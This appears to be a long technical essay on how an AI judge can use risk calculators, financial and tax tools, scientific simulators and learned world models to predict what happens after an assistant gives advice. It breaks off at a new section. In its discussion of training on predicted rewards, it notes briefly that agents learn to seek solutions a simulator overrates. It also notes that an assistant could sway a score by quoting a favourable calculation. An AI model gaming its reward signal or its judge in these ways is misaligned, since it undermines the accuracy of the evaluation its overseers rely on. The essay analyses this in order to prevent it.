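The Swedish patients had their strokes between 2005 and 2008, and the risk measured then may no longer hold. *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* notes that stroke rates in people with atrial fibrillation have since fallen overall. If the rate for this woman's group had fallen by a third, her real risk would be 3.2%, but the calculator would still return 4 points and the table would still give 4.8%, a mismatch that statisticians call a loss of calibration.

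The point for female sex shows how one part of a score can go out of date. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* covers 144,879 Finnish patients who were diagnosed between 2007 and 2018 and had not taken anticoagulants. In the early years, the score with the sex point was better at sorting patients by risk. By the end, the difference had largely disappeared, and one measure favoured the score without the sex point.

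It may still matter for this woman. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme*, a study of British records, found no difference between men and women at low risk. Among patients with at least 2 points on the new version, women consistently had more strokes, and this woman has at least 3 points. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a review, says that doctors have tended to undertreat women with the condition, which was one reason for including the point. But it also reports the European society's concern that the point complicates decisions and may not suit transgender and non-binary patients. The society based its change on expert consensus and advised using the new version where no locally validated alternative exists.

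Even a well-calibrated score may separate patients poorly. In the British records, both versions had a C-statistic between 0.62 and 0.71. The C-statistic is the chance that a patient who had a stroke scored higher than one who didn't, and guessing would give 0.5. Two people with 4 points can have quite different risks for reasons the score leaves out.

In a rare test of calculators against real outcomes, Jin and colleagues applied AgentMD to the admission notes of 9,822 hospital patients and checked who died in hospital. Of the 604 calculators that suited at least one patient who died, only 113 (19%) ranked patients by risk of death better than GPT-4 did from the notes alone. The comparison put some calculators at a disadvantage because they predict other events or deaths years later, and it was noisy because most calculators suited fewer than 100 patients. Still, AgentMD had more than doubled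 GPT-4's accuracy on exam-style questions, so gains on such questions are weak evidence of how well a calculator predicts what happens to patients. A judge should use a calculator only for the outcome and the kind of patient that its developers studied.

### From a risk to the effect of advice

Suppose one assistant advises the woman to take an anticoagulant and another says she doesn't need one. The judge runs CHA₂DS₂-VASc for both futures and gets 4 each time, because the score has no input for the drug. The score estimates how often people like her have strokes without treatment, but the judge needs to know how much treatment would change that.

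Scores whose inputs do change can be more misleading. In the HEART example, the man got a point for high cholesterol because he was taking atorvastatin. If he followed advice to stop taking it, a judge that recalculated the score from his new list of medicines might remove that point and predict a lower risk. The score reflects differences between people, and changing one of a person's inputs does not necessarily give them the same risk as people who already had the lower score.

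To get from a risk to an effect, the judge needs a second source, preferably randomised trials. Hart, Pearce and Aguilar (2007) combined six trials that compared warfarin, an older anticoagulant, with a placebo or no treatment. Warfarin reduced strokes by 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 74%. The calculation is then

risk with treatment = risk without treatment × (1 − relative reduction).

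For the woman without the TIA, this is 4.8% × 0.36 ≈ 1.7%.

| | TIA missed | TIA counted |
|---|---|---|
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc (newer version) | 4 (3) | 6 (5) |
| Yearly stroke risk without treatment | 4.8% | 9.7% |
| Yearly stroke risk with treatment | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Strokes prevented per 1,000 such patients a year | 31 | 62 |

The missed line therefore also halves the predicted benefit. This error matters more here than the uncertainty in the trials, which gives a range of 24 to 36 strokes prevented in the first column and 48 to 72 in the second. It would not change the usual recommendation, since European guidelines advise an anticoagulant at a score of 2 or more on the newer version. But it could affect how a judge weighs the drug's benefit against its harms, or how strongly it penalises the assistant that advised against treatment.

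This step assumes that the relative reduction is the same at every level of risk, which is why twice the risk gives exactly twice the benefit. It also assumes that the woman resembles the people in the trials and would take the drug as regularly as they did, though an assistant's advice may not lead her to do so. The Swedish rates come from people whose doctors had not prescribed an anticoagulant, perhaps because they were frail or seemed to be at low risk, so her own risk without one may differ. The trial figure also includes strokes caused by bleeding, which the Swedish rates leave out. Many patients now take newer drugs instead of warfarin, so a judge should use the trials of the drug that the assistant recommended.

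The judge has to do the same for harms. Zhao and colleagues pair CHA₂DS₂-VASc with HAS-BLED, a score for the risk of major bleeding. Like CHA₂DS₂-VASc, it gives a patient's risk, but the judge needs the increase in risk that the drug causes. In the trials that Hart and colleagues reviewed, major bleeding outside the skull rose by no more than about 3 cases per 1,000 patients a year, but trials often exclude people who bleed easily and monitor the rest closely. Weighing a stroke against a bleed also requires a value judgement, which neither score provides.

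The judge also needs the results as probabilities. Out of 1,000 women like this one but with no TIA, about 952 would have no stroke in the next year without the drug, and about 983 with it. A simulator that wrote one likely story for each piece of advice would describe a year without a stroke both times, so the judge would see no difference between the two pieces of advice.

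## Using financial and scientific models

A correct calculator gives a loan payment to the cent because the payment follows from the contract, whereas a stroke rate is an estimate that may differ from a patient's real risk. The difficulty in finance is deciding which calculation answers the question. The same is true of tax software and scientific simulators, which give exact results within a model that someone chose.

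### Three correct calculations for one mortgage

Suppose a homeowner has just borrowed $300,000 for 30 years at a fixed 7%. An assistant advises replacing the loan with a new 30-year loan at 6%, which costs $6,000 in fees. The monthly payment on a loan of P dollars, at a monthly interest rate r over n months, is

payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

Over 360 months, this gives monthly payments of $1,995.91 at 7% (r = 0.07/12) and $1,798.65 at 6% (r = 0.06/12). The homeowner would pay $197.26 less each month at 6%.

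Many lenders' tools, such as Citi's *Mortgage Refinance Calculator*, calculate the simple break-even, which is how long the lower payments take to cover the fees. Here it is 6,000 / 197.26, or about 30 months.

The simple break-even calculation leaves out the remaining debt. In the first month, the homeowner pays $1,750 in interest at 7% and $1,500 at 6%, so the cheaper loan also repays $52.74 more of the principal (the amount borrowed). Together with the lower payment, this leaves the homeowner $250 better off that month. After 24 months, the homeowner has paid $4,734 less and owes $292,405 instead of $293,685, a total gain of $6,014. Counting the debt therefore moves break-even to about 24 months.

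Both calculations are correct, but they give opposite results for a homeowner who sells after 27 months. Lower payments alone have saved $5,326, which is $674 less than the fees. With the smaller debt included, the homeowner is $768 ahead. The second figure is better for a sale, because the homeowner keeps whatever is left after repaying the loan. The first may matter more to someone struggling to pay monthly bills.

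Both break-evens compare refinancing with keeping the 7% loan for good. But the homeowner could also wait for a still lower rate and pay the fees only once. Agarwal, Driscoll and Laibson (2013), in *Optimal Mortgage Refinancing*, derived a rule for this choice. It gives the smallest fall in the interest rate, x, at which refinancing is better than waiting:

x = (φ + W(−e^−φ)) / ψ

ψ = √(2(ρ + λ)) / σ

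φ = 1 + ψ × (ρ + λ) × c / (1 − τ)

Here ρ is the homeowner's yearly discount rate after inflation, σ is the yearly standard deviation of mortgage rates, c is the fees as a share of the loan, and τ is the tax rate at which the homeowner can deduct interest. λ is the yearly rate at which the debt shrinks in real terms for reasons other than refinancing. W is the Lambert W function, where W(y) is the number w, no lower than −1, for which w × e^w = y.

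Suppose ρ is 5%, σ is 1.1 percentage points, c is 2% and the homeowner deducts nothing. Let λ be 14%, made up of a 10% yearly chance of moving, 3% inflation and 1% for scheduled repayment. Then ψ is about 56.0, φ is 1.213 and x is 1.31 percentage points. The offered rate is one percentage point lower, so the homeowner should wait for a rate of about 5.7%.

This is consistent with the break-evens. Refinancing now is better than never refinancing for anyone who stays longer than 24 months, but waiting may be better still. A judge has to compare the advice with some alternative, and the verdict here depends on whether that alternative is never refinancing or waiting.

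The assumptions can also change the decision. If mortgage rates were half as variable, x would fall to 0.97 points and the homeowner should refinance at once. *Optimal Mortgage Refinancing* reports thresholds that typically range from one to two points for its chosen inputs. *Supplementary Materials for Optimal Mortgage Refinancing* describes a spreadsheet for the rule and advises most users to leave the advanced settings alone. That advice is reasonable for a homeowner, but a judge that follows it adopts the paper's assumptions without stating them.

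### What the calculators cannot supply

A mortgage calculator cannot work out how long the homeowner will stay or what the lender will charge. The table shows how the result of the refinancing example changes when one input changes. Each result includes the smaller debt.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The homeowner sells after 20 months | About $1,000 worse off |
| The homeowner sells after seven years | About $15,000 better off |
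| The $6,000 could have earned 5% a year elsewhere | Break-even after 26 months |
| The homeowner deducts interest from income taxed at 22% | Break-even after 31 months |
| Fees are $18,000 | Break-even after six years |

The last row is realistic. Chase's *How much does it cost to refinance a mortgage?* (2025) puts the usual cost at 2% to 6% of the loan, so $6,000 is at the bottom of the range.

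How the homeowner uses the lower payment can matter far more than any of these. If the old loan has $300,000 outstanding and 20 years left, with a monthly payment of $2,325.90, a new 30-year loan at 6% cuts the payment by $527, and the simple break-even comes after 11 months. But a homeowner who makes the new payments for the full 30 years will pay about $95,000 more in total, including the fees. One who keeps paying $2,325.90 a month will clear the new loan in a little over 17 years and pay about $69,000 less. According to Citi's page, a longer loan can cost more overall, but no calculator can predict whether this homeowner will keep up the higher payments.

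A judge can assign probabilities to some of these unknowns. If the homeowner has a 10% chance of moving each year, the chance of still being there is 81% (0.9²) after 24 months and 77% after 30. So for a typical homeowner, the choice of break-even changes the forecast by only about four percentage points. The judge would do better to look in the conversation for signs that this person plans to move.

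### Tax and benefit engines

Language models can get tax returns wrong even though the law sets the rules, which might seem to leave less room for choice. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the information needed for 51 fairly simple American tax returns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, got every checked line exactly right on 32% of the returns, and within $5 on 52%.

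Many of these small discrepancies came from using the wrong method. For $26,000 of taxable income, one model applied the tax brackets and got $16,550 × 10% + $9,450 × 12% = $2,789. The official instructions require a printed table, which gives $2,792 for every income from $26,000 up to $26,050. Someone judging advice can ignore a $3 difference, but another model used the wrong poverty line for a health-insurance credit ($15,060 instead of $14,580), which led to further mistakes on the form.

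Newer models still have trouble with the same returns if they work unaided. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, instead had models turn the tax forms into a program:

1. An ordinary program extracts each line of a form, and a language model writes a function to calculate it from the official instructions.
2. The system runs these functions on a few worked returns for which it knows the correct value of every line.
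3. Where a line is wrong, the model rewrites that function, and the system runs the returns again.
4. The finished program, more than 10,000 lines long, calculates the *TaxCalcBench* returns, which played no part in the repairs.

The table gives the percentage of 2025 returns with every line correct. "Ordinary debugging" means the model revised the program as a whole instead of line by line.

| Model | Unaided | Web search | Program, first draft | Line-by-line repair | Ordinary debugging |
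|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38.0 | 66.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.0 | 64.0 | 52.5 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 72.5 | 92.5 |

GPT-6's first draft of the program was already 95% accurate, so most of its gain came from writing a program rather than repairing it. The Claude models needed the repairs, and did better with ordinary debugging than with the method the paper proposes. The columns are not exactly comparable because they seem to be based on different numbers of returns. The figures without a program are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 returns, and those with a program are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40.

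Even 100% on these returns doesn't prove the program correct. The test returns exercised only about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths that a calculation can take. An error in an untested branch would affect everyone whose return follows that branch. Han and colleagues also compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's functions with a reference program. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. Six of these differences were the model's mistakes. The seventh was an error in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. For 2024 returns, GPT-5.5's program got only 35% fully right, mainly because it miscalculated the refund line.

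Instead of writing a new program, a developer can use a maintained engine. *policyengine* (Ahmadi, Ghenis and colleagues, 2026) describes PolicyEngine, open-source software for tax and benefit rules. In *PolicyBench v2* (Max Ghenis, 2026), three models estimated 14 taxes, benefits and related figures for 100 invented households. All 4,200 answers matched the reference exactly when the models used the engine, compared with 62–71% within 10% of the reference when they didn't.

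However, the test's design made this result almost certain. The reference answers were PolicyEngine's own outputs, which PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* documentation distinguishes from "administrative truth". The scoring program also read the engine's result directly, because it had mistakenly picked up incomes when searching the models' wordy replies for the answer. If a model left out the household's details, the software supplied them. Like the RiskAgent questions, the test therefore shows that models can operate the tool, but not that the tool's results match what a tax office would decide. It also doesn't test whether models can extract a household's details from a conversation.

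For benefits, extracting the facts may be the larger problem. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests answers to questions about SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, against criteria that policy experts checked. Models averaged 28.2% when they had to answer immediately, 32.7% with web search, 52.7% when they could ask a simulated applicant follow-up questions, and 58.4% with both. By October 2026, the best model had reached 76.9% with both. A judge can't ask follow-up questions, so it may lack the facts that would help most. Models also did poorly when the answer depended on a local office's procedures, which often aren't in any published manual.

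Even when the facts are known, choosing the right rule is harder than applying it. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), agents answered 193 questions, mainly about corporate tax, using a calculator, web search and a tool that looks up legal texts. The best score was 88% on numerical questions but 71% on questions about disputes, procedure and which rulings apply. The top model overall, Claude Fable 5.1, met all the experts' requirements on only 49% of the questions. A judge would find an exact calculation just as convincing if it used the wrong rule.

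### Scientific simulators

Researchers have been connecting language models to scientific software for several years. *Mind's Eye* (2022) ran a physics simulation and put its result in the model's prompt, and *ChemCrow* (2023) gave a model a set of chemistry tools. *SimulRAG* (2025) uses simulators to ground long answers to scientific questions.

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models benefit from using PHREEQC, a program that calculates the chemistry of water and dissolved minerals. A judge could use it to predict whether a treatment for acidic well water would leave scale in the pipes. The test had 200 questions, each with four possible answers. Models had to write an input file, run the program and find the relevant figure in its output. The last column shows how many questions each model answered correctly by itself but got wrong with PHREEQC.

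| Model | Without PHREEQC | With PHREEQC | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 10 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 14 of 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 19 of 54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 32 of 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 24 of 55 |

Longer reasoning did not replace the simulator. When prompted to reason step by step without PHREEQC, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 140 times as much text but scored only six points higher.

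Zhang and colleagues conclude from the last column that tool use makes models lose some correct answers while gaining others. A simpler explanation, which fits most of the figures, is that many of the earlier correct answers were probably lucky guesses among four options, so the models had little knowledge to lose. Opus 4.6 lost 17% of its earlier correct answers, almost the same as its 16.5% error rate on all questions with PHREEQC. The other models show a similar pattern, except GPT-5.4, which lost 35% against an overall error rate of 27.5%.

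A weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, did lose accuracy overall, falling from 38.5% to 23.5%, because it gave no usable answer to 150 of the questions. It had received an outline of the output and used up its allowed steps looking for the right section. Its accuracy reached 47% when its prompt included up to 100,000 characters of the output.

When GPT-5.4 failed, the simulator, PHREEQC, had usually run properly. An expert reviewed the model's 55 errors and found that in 33 it had confidently set up the wrong problem. In another 12, the right answer was in the output but the model didn't use it. PHREEQC failed to run properly in only three. Opus 4.6 made subtler mistakes in an earlier evaluation. In one, it left out a keyword, so PHREEQC used the acidity stated in the question instead of calculating it. The program ran normally and returned a plausible number, which the model used. A judge that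 checks only whether its tool ran without errors would miss this mistake, as it would miss a mortgage calculation that uses the wrong alternative.

Many questions have no established simulator. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were right 14–26% of the time, compared with about 20% for human experts. Background knowledge selected by experts improved the predictions. These results suggest that unaided predictions about a new physical situation deserve little weight, even when the model explains the science well.

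A language model can also write a simulator. *SimAuthor* (Wang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had models write and revise programs that generate heart sounds, breathing sounds and other body signals, then compared the output with real recordings. Of the 138 revisions examined, 111 changed the program's structure, and these produced 86% of the improvement in its score. Adjusting numbers within the original program contributed much less, so the choice of simulation model was the main source of error here too. But a program that reproduces recorded heartbeats could still be wrong about how a drug would change them, because several mechanisms can produce the same signal.

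### Questions to ask before trusting a model

Before using any of these models, a developer should find out what its makers validated it against. Agreement with independent cases, such as the accountants' tax returns, is much better evidence than agreement with the model's own output, as in *PolicyBench v2*. The developer should also check whether anyone has compared the model's predictions with what later happened to people, which is necessary for a model of how borrowers behave but not for a mortgage formula.

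A developer also needs to check that the case lies within the range of that validation. The *TaxCalcBench* returns cover only federal tax for fairly simple situations, so a perfect score on them is little evidence of accuracy for someone with income from two countries. Agarwal and colleagues' spreadsheet is for replacing one fixed-rate loan with another. PHREEQC relies on a database of chemical constants, and a database suited to fresh water can be badly wrong for concentrated brine. The developer can write such limits into the judge as conditions and have it mark the outcome as unchecked when a case falls outside them.

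Few calculators report uncertainty, and a result that looks exact can be very uncertain. Running the calculator with a range of inputs, as with values missing from medical notes, shows whether the verdict changes. The judge should also try a second model where one exists, because varying the inputs to the simple break-even calculation would not reveal that it ignores the debt.

Finally, whoever chose the model's assumptions may have had a different purpose from the user's. A lender that earns money from new loans has reason to emphasise a lower monthly payment. Researchers have no such interest, but they still had to choose a typical homeowner. Montana State University's *Refinancing a Mortgage* says a public break-even worksheet gives a "ballpark estimate". That is adequate for deciding whether to call a lender, but not for choosing between two close pieces of advice. As with the list of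 outcomes, the developer should settle the calculation and the alternative before the judge reads the advice, so that an assistant can't influence the score by quoting the simple break-even.

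## Running code and combining real with predicted results

Sometimes a judge can try an action before anyone relies on it. Suppose an assistant writes a script that removes duplicate customers from a company's database. A judge can run the script on a copy and see whether it crashes, how long it takes and which rows it deletes. Unlike a mortgage calculation, this doesn't require choosing a model of how the script behaves. But the run won't show whether the sales team will need one of the deleted rows next month, so the judge still has to predict that.

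Running code to test every proposal can cost too much. The best-studied case is AI research agents, language models that propose a change to an AI system, write the code and test it. Lin and colleagues estimate that testing one change to a small language model can take about 45 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). Training an agent on 25,600 such proposals would then take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, predicting the results of 16 proposals cost about $6.30, while running one typical experiment cost about $127. Because predictions cost so much less, recent systems predict most results and run only a few experiments.

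### How well models predict experiments

The same study has the broadest measurements of accuracy, with 2,653 records from nine settings that range from training small language models to making a finished model run faster. Claude Opus 5 read a description of each proposed change and predicted how much it would improve the result.

Earlier results from the same setting raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five kinds of language-model training, using results from four kinds to help rank proposals for the fifth raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73. Records of earlier results also mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models ranked proposals better with records (0.64) than the strongest did without them (0.62).

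A simulator can rank proposals well and still be wrong about the size of the gains. For proposed changes to a model's programming training, the average error was 6.0 percentage points without records and 4.2 with them. For maths training, the average error with records was 0.9 points. Some of that error was chance that no simulator could have predicted, because retraining the unchanged system gave scores with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

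Even imperfect predictions can help researchers choose which experiments to run. In the programming setting, the researchers used predictions to pick three of 16 proposals. On average, the best of the three fell short of the best of the 16 by 0.8 points when the predictions were made with records, 2.2 points when they were made without records, and 4.2 points when the choice was random.

### Choosing between a prediction and a run

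*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a rule for deciding when to run a program. The paper's simulator is a four-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 497,000 logged runs. Given a program, a description of the data, the installed software and the time limit, it predicts what the program would print, including error messages and the final score. On 1,700 new programs for tasks seen in training, its predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models without this training. On three tasks left out of training, its lead was smaller, at 53.3% against 42.1%.

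The simulator first outputs the type of error it expects, or "none". The probability it assigns to this first answer serves as its confidence. The agent writes several programs, uses the predictions to choose one or combine them, and then applies these rules:

- If the predicted score would be a new best, run the program, however confident the prediction is.
- If the simulator predicts that the program will exceed the time limit, don't run it.
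- Otherwise, run the program if confidence is below a threshold, and use the predicted output if it isn't.

The threshold is 0.50 for predicted successes. For predicted failures it is 0.56 or 0.83, depending on how the agent searches. A program that fails usually crashes within seconds, so checking it takes little time, while a successful one may train for hours. The first rule prevents the agent from submitting a program based only on a prediction.

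Across 17 tasks, these rules cut the time spent on real runs by 30–40%. Results on the competition leaderboards changed by between −0.9 and +4.7 percentile points, and most of these changes could be due to chance. In a separate test of one search method, skipping runs at random gave a similar final result but took more running time.

The rule for time limits is risky because the simulator was worst at predicting running time. It got the output right for only 46% of the programs that actually timed out. The agent also never runs a program that is predicted to time out, so it can't discover when that prediction is wrong.

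Confidence is only a rough guide to when a run is worthwhile, so it also helps to ask whether the result depends on something the simulator hasn't seen. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, the household text game. The simulator exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. In the database example, a simulator can tell from the code that the script matches customers by email address, but finding out how many real customers share an address requires running the script or looking at the data.

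### Training an agent on predicted results

An agent produces far more proposals in training than in use, so predicting their results saves more during training. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) developed World Model RL for this purpose. They trained agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a data-science website. An agent's score is its percentile on the human leaderboard, from 0 to 1.

The baseline is a standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each competition, the agent writes a group of eight solutions. Each solution's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average score, and training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely. Every solution needs its own isolated computer environment and can run for up to 20 minutes.

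World Model RL replaces most of these runs with predictions from a frozen language model, whose weights don't change during training. The agent started from the same model, so it can't be learning from a stronger one. The frozen model answers eight separate prompts about possible faults, such as missing files or wrong column names, and about the quality of the solution. A program combines the answers into a predicted score.

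Yang and colleagues divide the error in this score into two parts:

predicted score = true score + bias + noise.

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging many predictions for the same solution, and noise is the rest. If the simulator overrates all eight solutions in a group equally, subtracting the group's average removes the bias. Bias therefore affects training only when it differs between solutions in the same group.

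To measure these errors, Yang and colleagues also run the solutions in about one group in ten. Each solution in these "anchor groups" has both a predicted and a real score.

### Online Debiasing

The first correction, Online Debiasing, uses these pairs to learn what predicted scores have been worth in practice. It finds the function f that minimises

Σ (f(r̂ⱼ) − rⱼ)²,

where r̂ⱼ is the predicted score and rⱼ the real score of pair j. The only restriction is that f never decreases, so a higher prediction can't become a lower corrected score. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. The system then replaces every other predicted score r̂ with f(r̂) before calculating the advantages.

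In principle, the system refits f at every training step as new pairs arrive. In the experiments, it left predictions uncorrected until it had 200 pairs, then refitted f after every 64 new pairs.

For example, suppose an agent makes five proposals, A to E, and a simulator predicts how many percentile points each will gain. The developer runs A, which was predicted to gain 10 points and gains 4, and D, which was predicted to gain 4 and gains 1. The correction rises in a straight line between these two results and stays flat outside them. C's predicted gain of 6 is a third of the way from 4 to 10, so its corrected gain is 1 + (4 − 1)/3 = 2.

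| Proposal | Predicted gain | After running A and D | After also running C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 (real) | 4 (real) |
| B | 8 | 3 | 1.75 |
| C | 6 | 2 | −2 (real) |
| D | 4 | 1 (real) | 1 (real) |
| E | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The gains in the third column are smaller but in almost the same order. A is still the best proposal, but if a change must gain at least 3 points to be worth making, C and D no longer qualify.

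The last column shows the main weakness of this method. C loses 2 points, although its prediction was higher than D's. Since f isn't allowed to decrease, the best fit gives both predictions the average of the two results, −0.5. This also lowers the scores of B and E, although the developer has learned nothing new about them. C may have failed because the simulator overrates one kind of change, but f depends only on the predicted score, so it can't correct for that kind alone.

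### Inverse-Variance Denoising

The second correction gives real results more weight than predicted ones. Each group suggests a direction in which to adjust the agent's weights, known as a gradient. Inverse-Variance Denoising combines them as

combined gradient = (ρ × g_E + g_WM) / (ρ × n_E + n_WM).

Here g_E is the sum of the gradients from the n_E groups with real scores, and g_WM is the sum from the n_WM groups with corrected predictions. The weight ρ is the variance of a predicted group's gradient divided by that of a real group's. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives the combination with the least variance.

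In theory ρ = 1 + cσ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and c is a constant. Yang and colleagues estimate it as

ρ = 1 + η² / η²_cal,

where η² is the recent average squared gap between corrected and real scores in the anchor groups, and η²_cal is the same gap at the end of a warm-up phase. So ρ is 2 when the warm-up ends, and it rises if the predictions get worse. With one anchor group among eight, real results then make up 2/(2 + 7), or 22%, of the update instead of 12.5%.

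Yang and colleagues argue that this provides a safe fallback because real runs would take over when outcomes are unpredictable, but their formulas support only a weaker claim. The formulas cap ρ at 4, so a single anchor group among eight can supply at most 4/11, or 36%, of the update. ρ also compares the current error with the error at the end of the warm-up, so a simulator that was poor from the beginning would still start with a ρ of 2.

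Gao and colleagues' system compares possible actions by the predicted chance of success after each, and also tries some alternatives for real. It bases the weight of each comparison on how often earlier comparisons with a similar gap in predicted chance picked the better action. In a check that used real next states, the ranking was right 53% of the time for the smaller half of the gaps and 71% for the largest quarter. With a similar number of real steps, this method completed 87.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 63.5% for ordinary PPO.

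### What the convergence theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far an agent can end up below the best achievable average score. If it trains only on uncorrected predictions for T steps, the expected shortfall is at most

(1 − γμ/4)^T × Δ₀ + 32M²B²/μ + 4LγV_WM/μ.

Δ₀ is the initial shortfall, γ is the step size, B is the largest bias and V_WM is the variance of a predicted group's gradient. L, M and μ are constants of the training problem. The first term shrinks towards zero as training continues. The second term doesn't depend on T or γ, so training longer or taking smaller steps can't remove the effect of bias.

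With both corrections, the second term is divided by roughly 1 + T/T₀, where T₀ depends on how quickly the system learns the bias. The third is divided by 1 + V_WM/V_E, where V_E is the variance of a real group's gradient. The effect of bias then fades with training, but only under these assumptions:

- The average score changes smoothly as the agent's weights change, and it always slopes upwards unless the agent is already at the best score. The agent therefore can't get stuck at a mediocre solution, which is a convenient assumption but an unlikely one for a language model.
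- The bias depends only on the true score, and better solutions never get lower predictions on average.
- Noise is limited in size and independent from one solution to the next.
- True scores take a limited number of values. The simulator's average prediction differs for each value, and every value keeps appearing in the anchor groups.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. It requires that two equally good solutions get the same prediction on average, so it fails if the simulator overrates one kind of solution, as with proposal C. An agent in training tends to find overrated solutions because they earn more reward than they should.

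### A third of the computing time

Yang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 and tested them on 14 new Kaggle competitions from the MLE-Dojo collection and 60 from the DSBench collection. The table gives average leaderboard percentiles.

| Training | GPU-hours (4B / 9B) | MLE-Dojo (4B / 9B) | DSBench (4B / 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.3 / 9.6 | 17.1 / 23.9 |
| Real runs only (GRPO) | 883 / 1,174 | 15.2 / 18.8 | 25.7 / 31.2 |
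| Predictions only | 269 / 330 | 12.9 / 16.1 | 23.1 / 28.0 |
| Both, uncorrected | not reported | 13.5 / 16.8 | 25.3 / 29.5 |
| World Model RL | 286 / 349 | 16.4 / 21.6 | 28.8 / 32.8 |

World Model RL reduced computing time relative to standard training by a factor of 3.1 for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. Training on uncorrected predictions alone achieved 56% to 71% of the improvement from real runs. Simply mixing in some real results still left the agents performing worse than agents given standard training. Adding only Online Debiasing to this mixture raised scores by 2.2 to 2.8 points, and adding only Inverse-Variance Denoising raised them by 0.9 to 1.7.

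World Model RL also scored higher than standard training in all four comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The theorem doesn't explain this difference, because it shows only that the two methods approach the same best score. The paper's table gives no margins of error and the test covered only 14 competitions, so the safer conclusion is that World Model RL matched standard training at about a third of the cost.

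### Choosing which proposals to run

World Model RL reduces each real result to a pair of numbers. Lin and colleagues keep the whole record. Their system, LM2LM, trains an agent to propose changes to how language models are built and trained. The simulator is GPT-6 Sol, which is also frozen and reads the results of 100 earlier experiments in its prompt. Three times during training, the developers run the 30 or so untested proposals that the simulator rates highest and add the results:

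new records = old records + (task, proposal, measured gain) for each proposal run.

The simulator with updated records stayed 61% accurate at picking the better of two proposals, while one with fixed records fell below chance. This comparison involved two agents whose proposals had diverged, so Lin and colleagues also scored the same set of proposals with both sets of records. Late in training, accuracy on that set was 46% with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

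Running the highest-rated proposals makes sense because training will reinforce them. In one case, the simulator predicted a reward of between +0.7 and +1.25 for changing how much text a model called NanoChat processes between updates, but the real value was about −1.46. With fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals that included this change rose from about 30% to 79%. In LM2LM, the first round of real runs tested the change seven times, and it made the model worse in five. The simulator then rated it at −1.66, and the share of proposals that included it fell to 8%. World Model RL's correction could not have lowered the change's score without also lowering the score of every other proposal with a similar prediction.

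Choosing proposals at random for the real runs gave an average gain of 10.8 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text), compared with 17.1 for choosing the highest-rated ones. One randomly chosen change happened to improve the model it was tested on by 1.43%. The simulator applied this result too widely and began rewarding the change in related models, until the change made up 53% of the final test proposals for that family, where it did harm on average.

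### Why advice offers few anchors

These methods work because running the code is fast, inexpensive and repeatable. A Kaggle solution gets its score within 20 minutes, and a failed run wastes some computing time but harms nobody. A researcher can run the changed and unchanged systems side by side, and can repeat both to see how much the results vary by chance.

The results of advice can take years to appear, and can be observed only for the option the person chose. World Model RL made no correction until it had 200 pairs of predicted and real scores. If each outcome took five years to appear, so would the first correction, and it would be based on advice from an assistant that had since changed.

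Chance is also a much bigger problem with people. If one piece of advice carries a 10% risk of default and another a 15% risk, a developer would need to follow about 700 borrowers per piece of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The developer would also have to assign the advice at random, or other differences between the two groups could explain the result.

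LM2LM runs the proposals that the simulator rates highest because some of them are probably overrated. This would be hard to justify if the proposals were advice, because it would mean asking people to follow recommendations partly to find out which ones are bad.

Some consequences of advice appear quickly. Within a week or two, a developer may learn whether a tenant sent the suggested letter, whether the landlord replied and whether a payment went through. The developer can use these results to correct predictions of the same kind, but not to correct a prediction that the tenant will still be in the flat in three years. A simulator that predicts the landlord's reply correctly could still greatly underestimate the risk of eviction.

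## Separating checkable claims from the rest of a prediction

If a judge gives a whole prediction one score, a correct mortgage payment can make the guesses around it look better supported than they are. A developer can avoid this by having the judge take the prediction apart:

1. Split the predicted outcome into single claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the others. For example, "it ends in 2046" becomes "her current mortgage ends in 2046".
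3. Sort the claims into present facts, calculations, forecasts that will resolve later, and statements that nothing available can settle.
4. Check the facts against documents, and repeat the calculations with a tool.
5. Score the remainder separately.

The *residual* is everything the judge can't check when it gives the score. It includes forecasts, even though someone can compare them with the outcome later. It also includes claims about what the person will feel and what would have happened if she had ignored the advice.

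### Ten claims about one borrower

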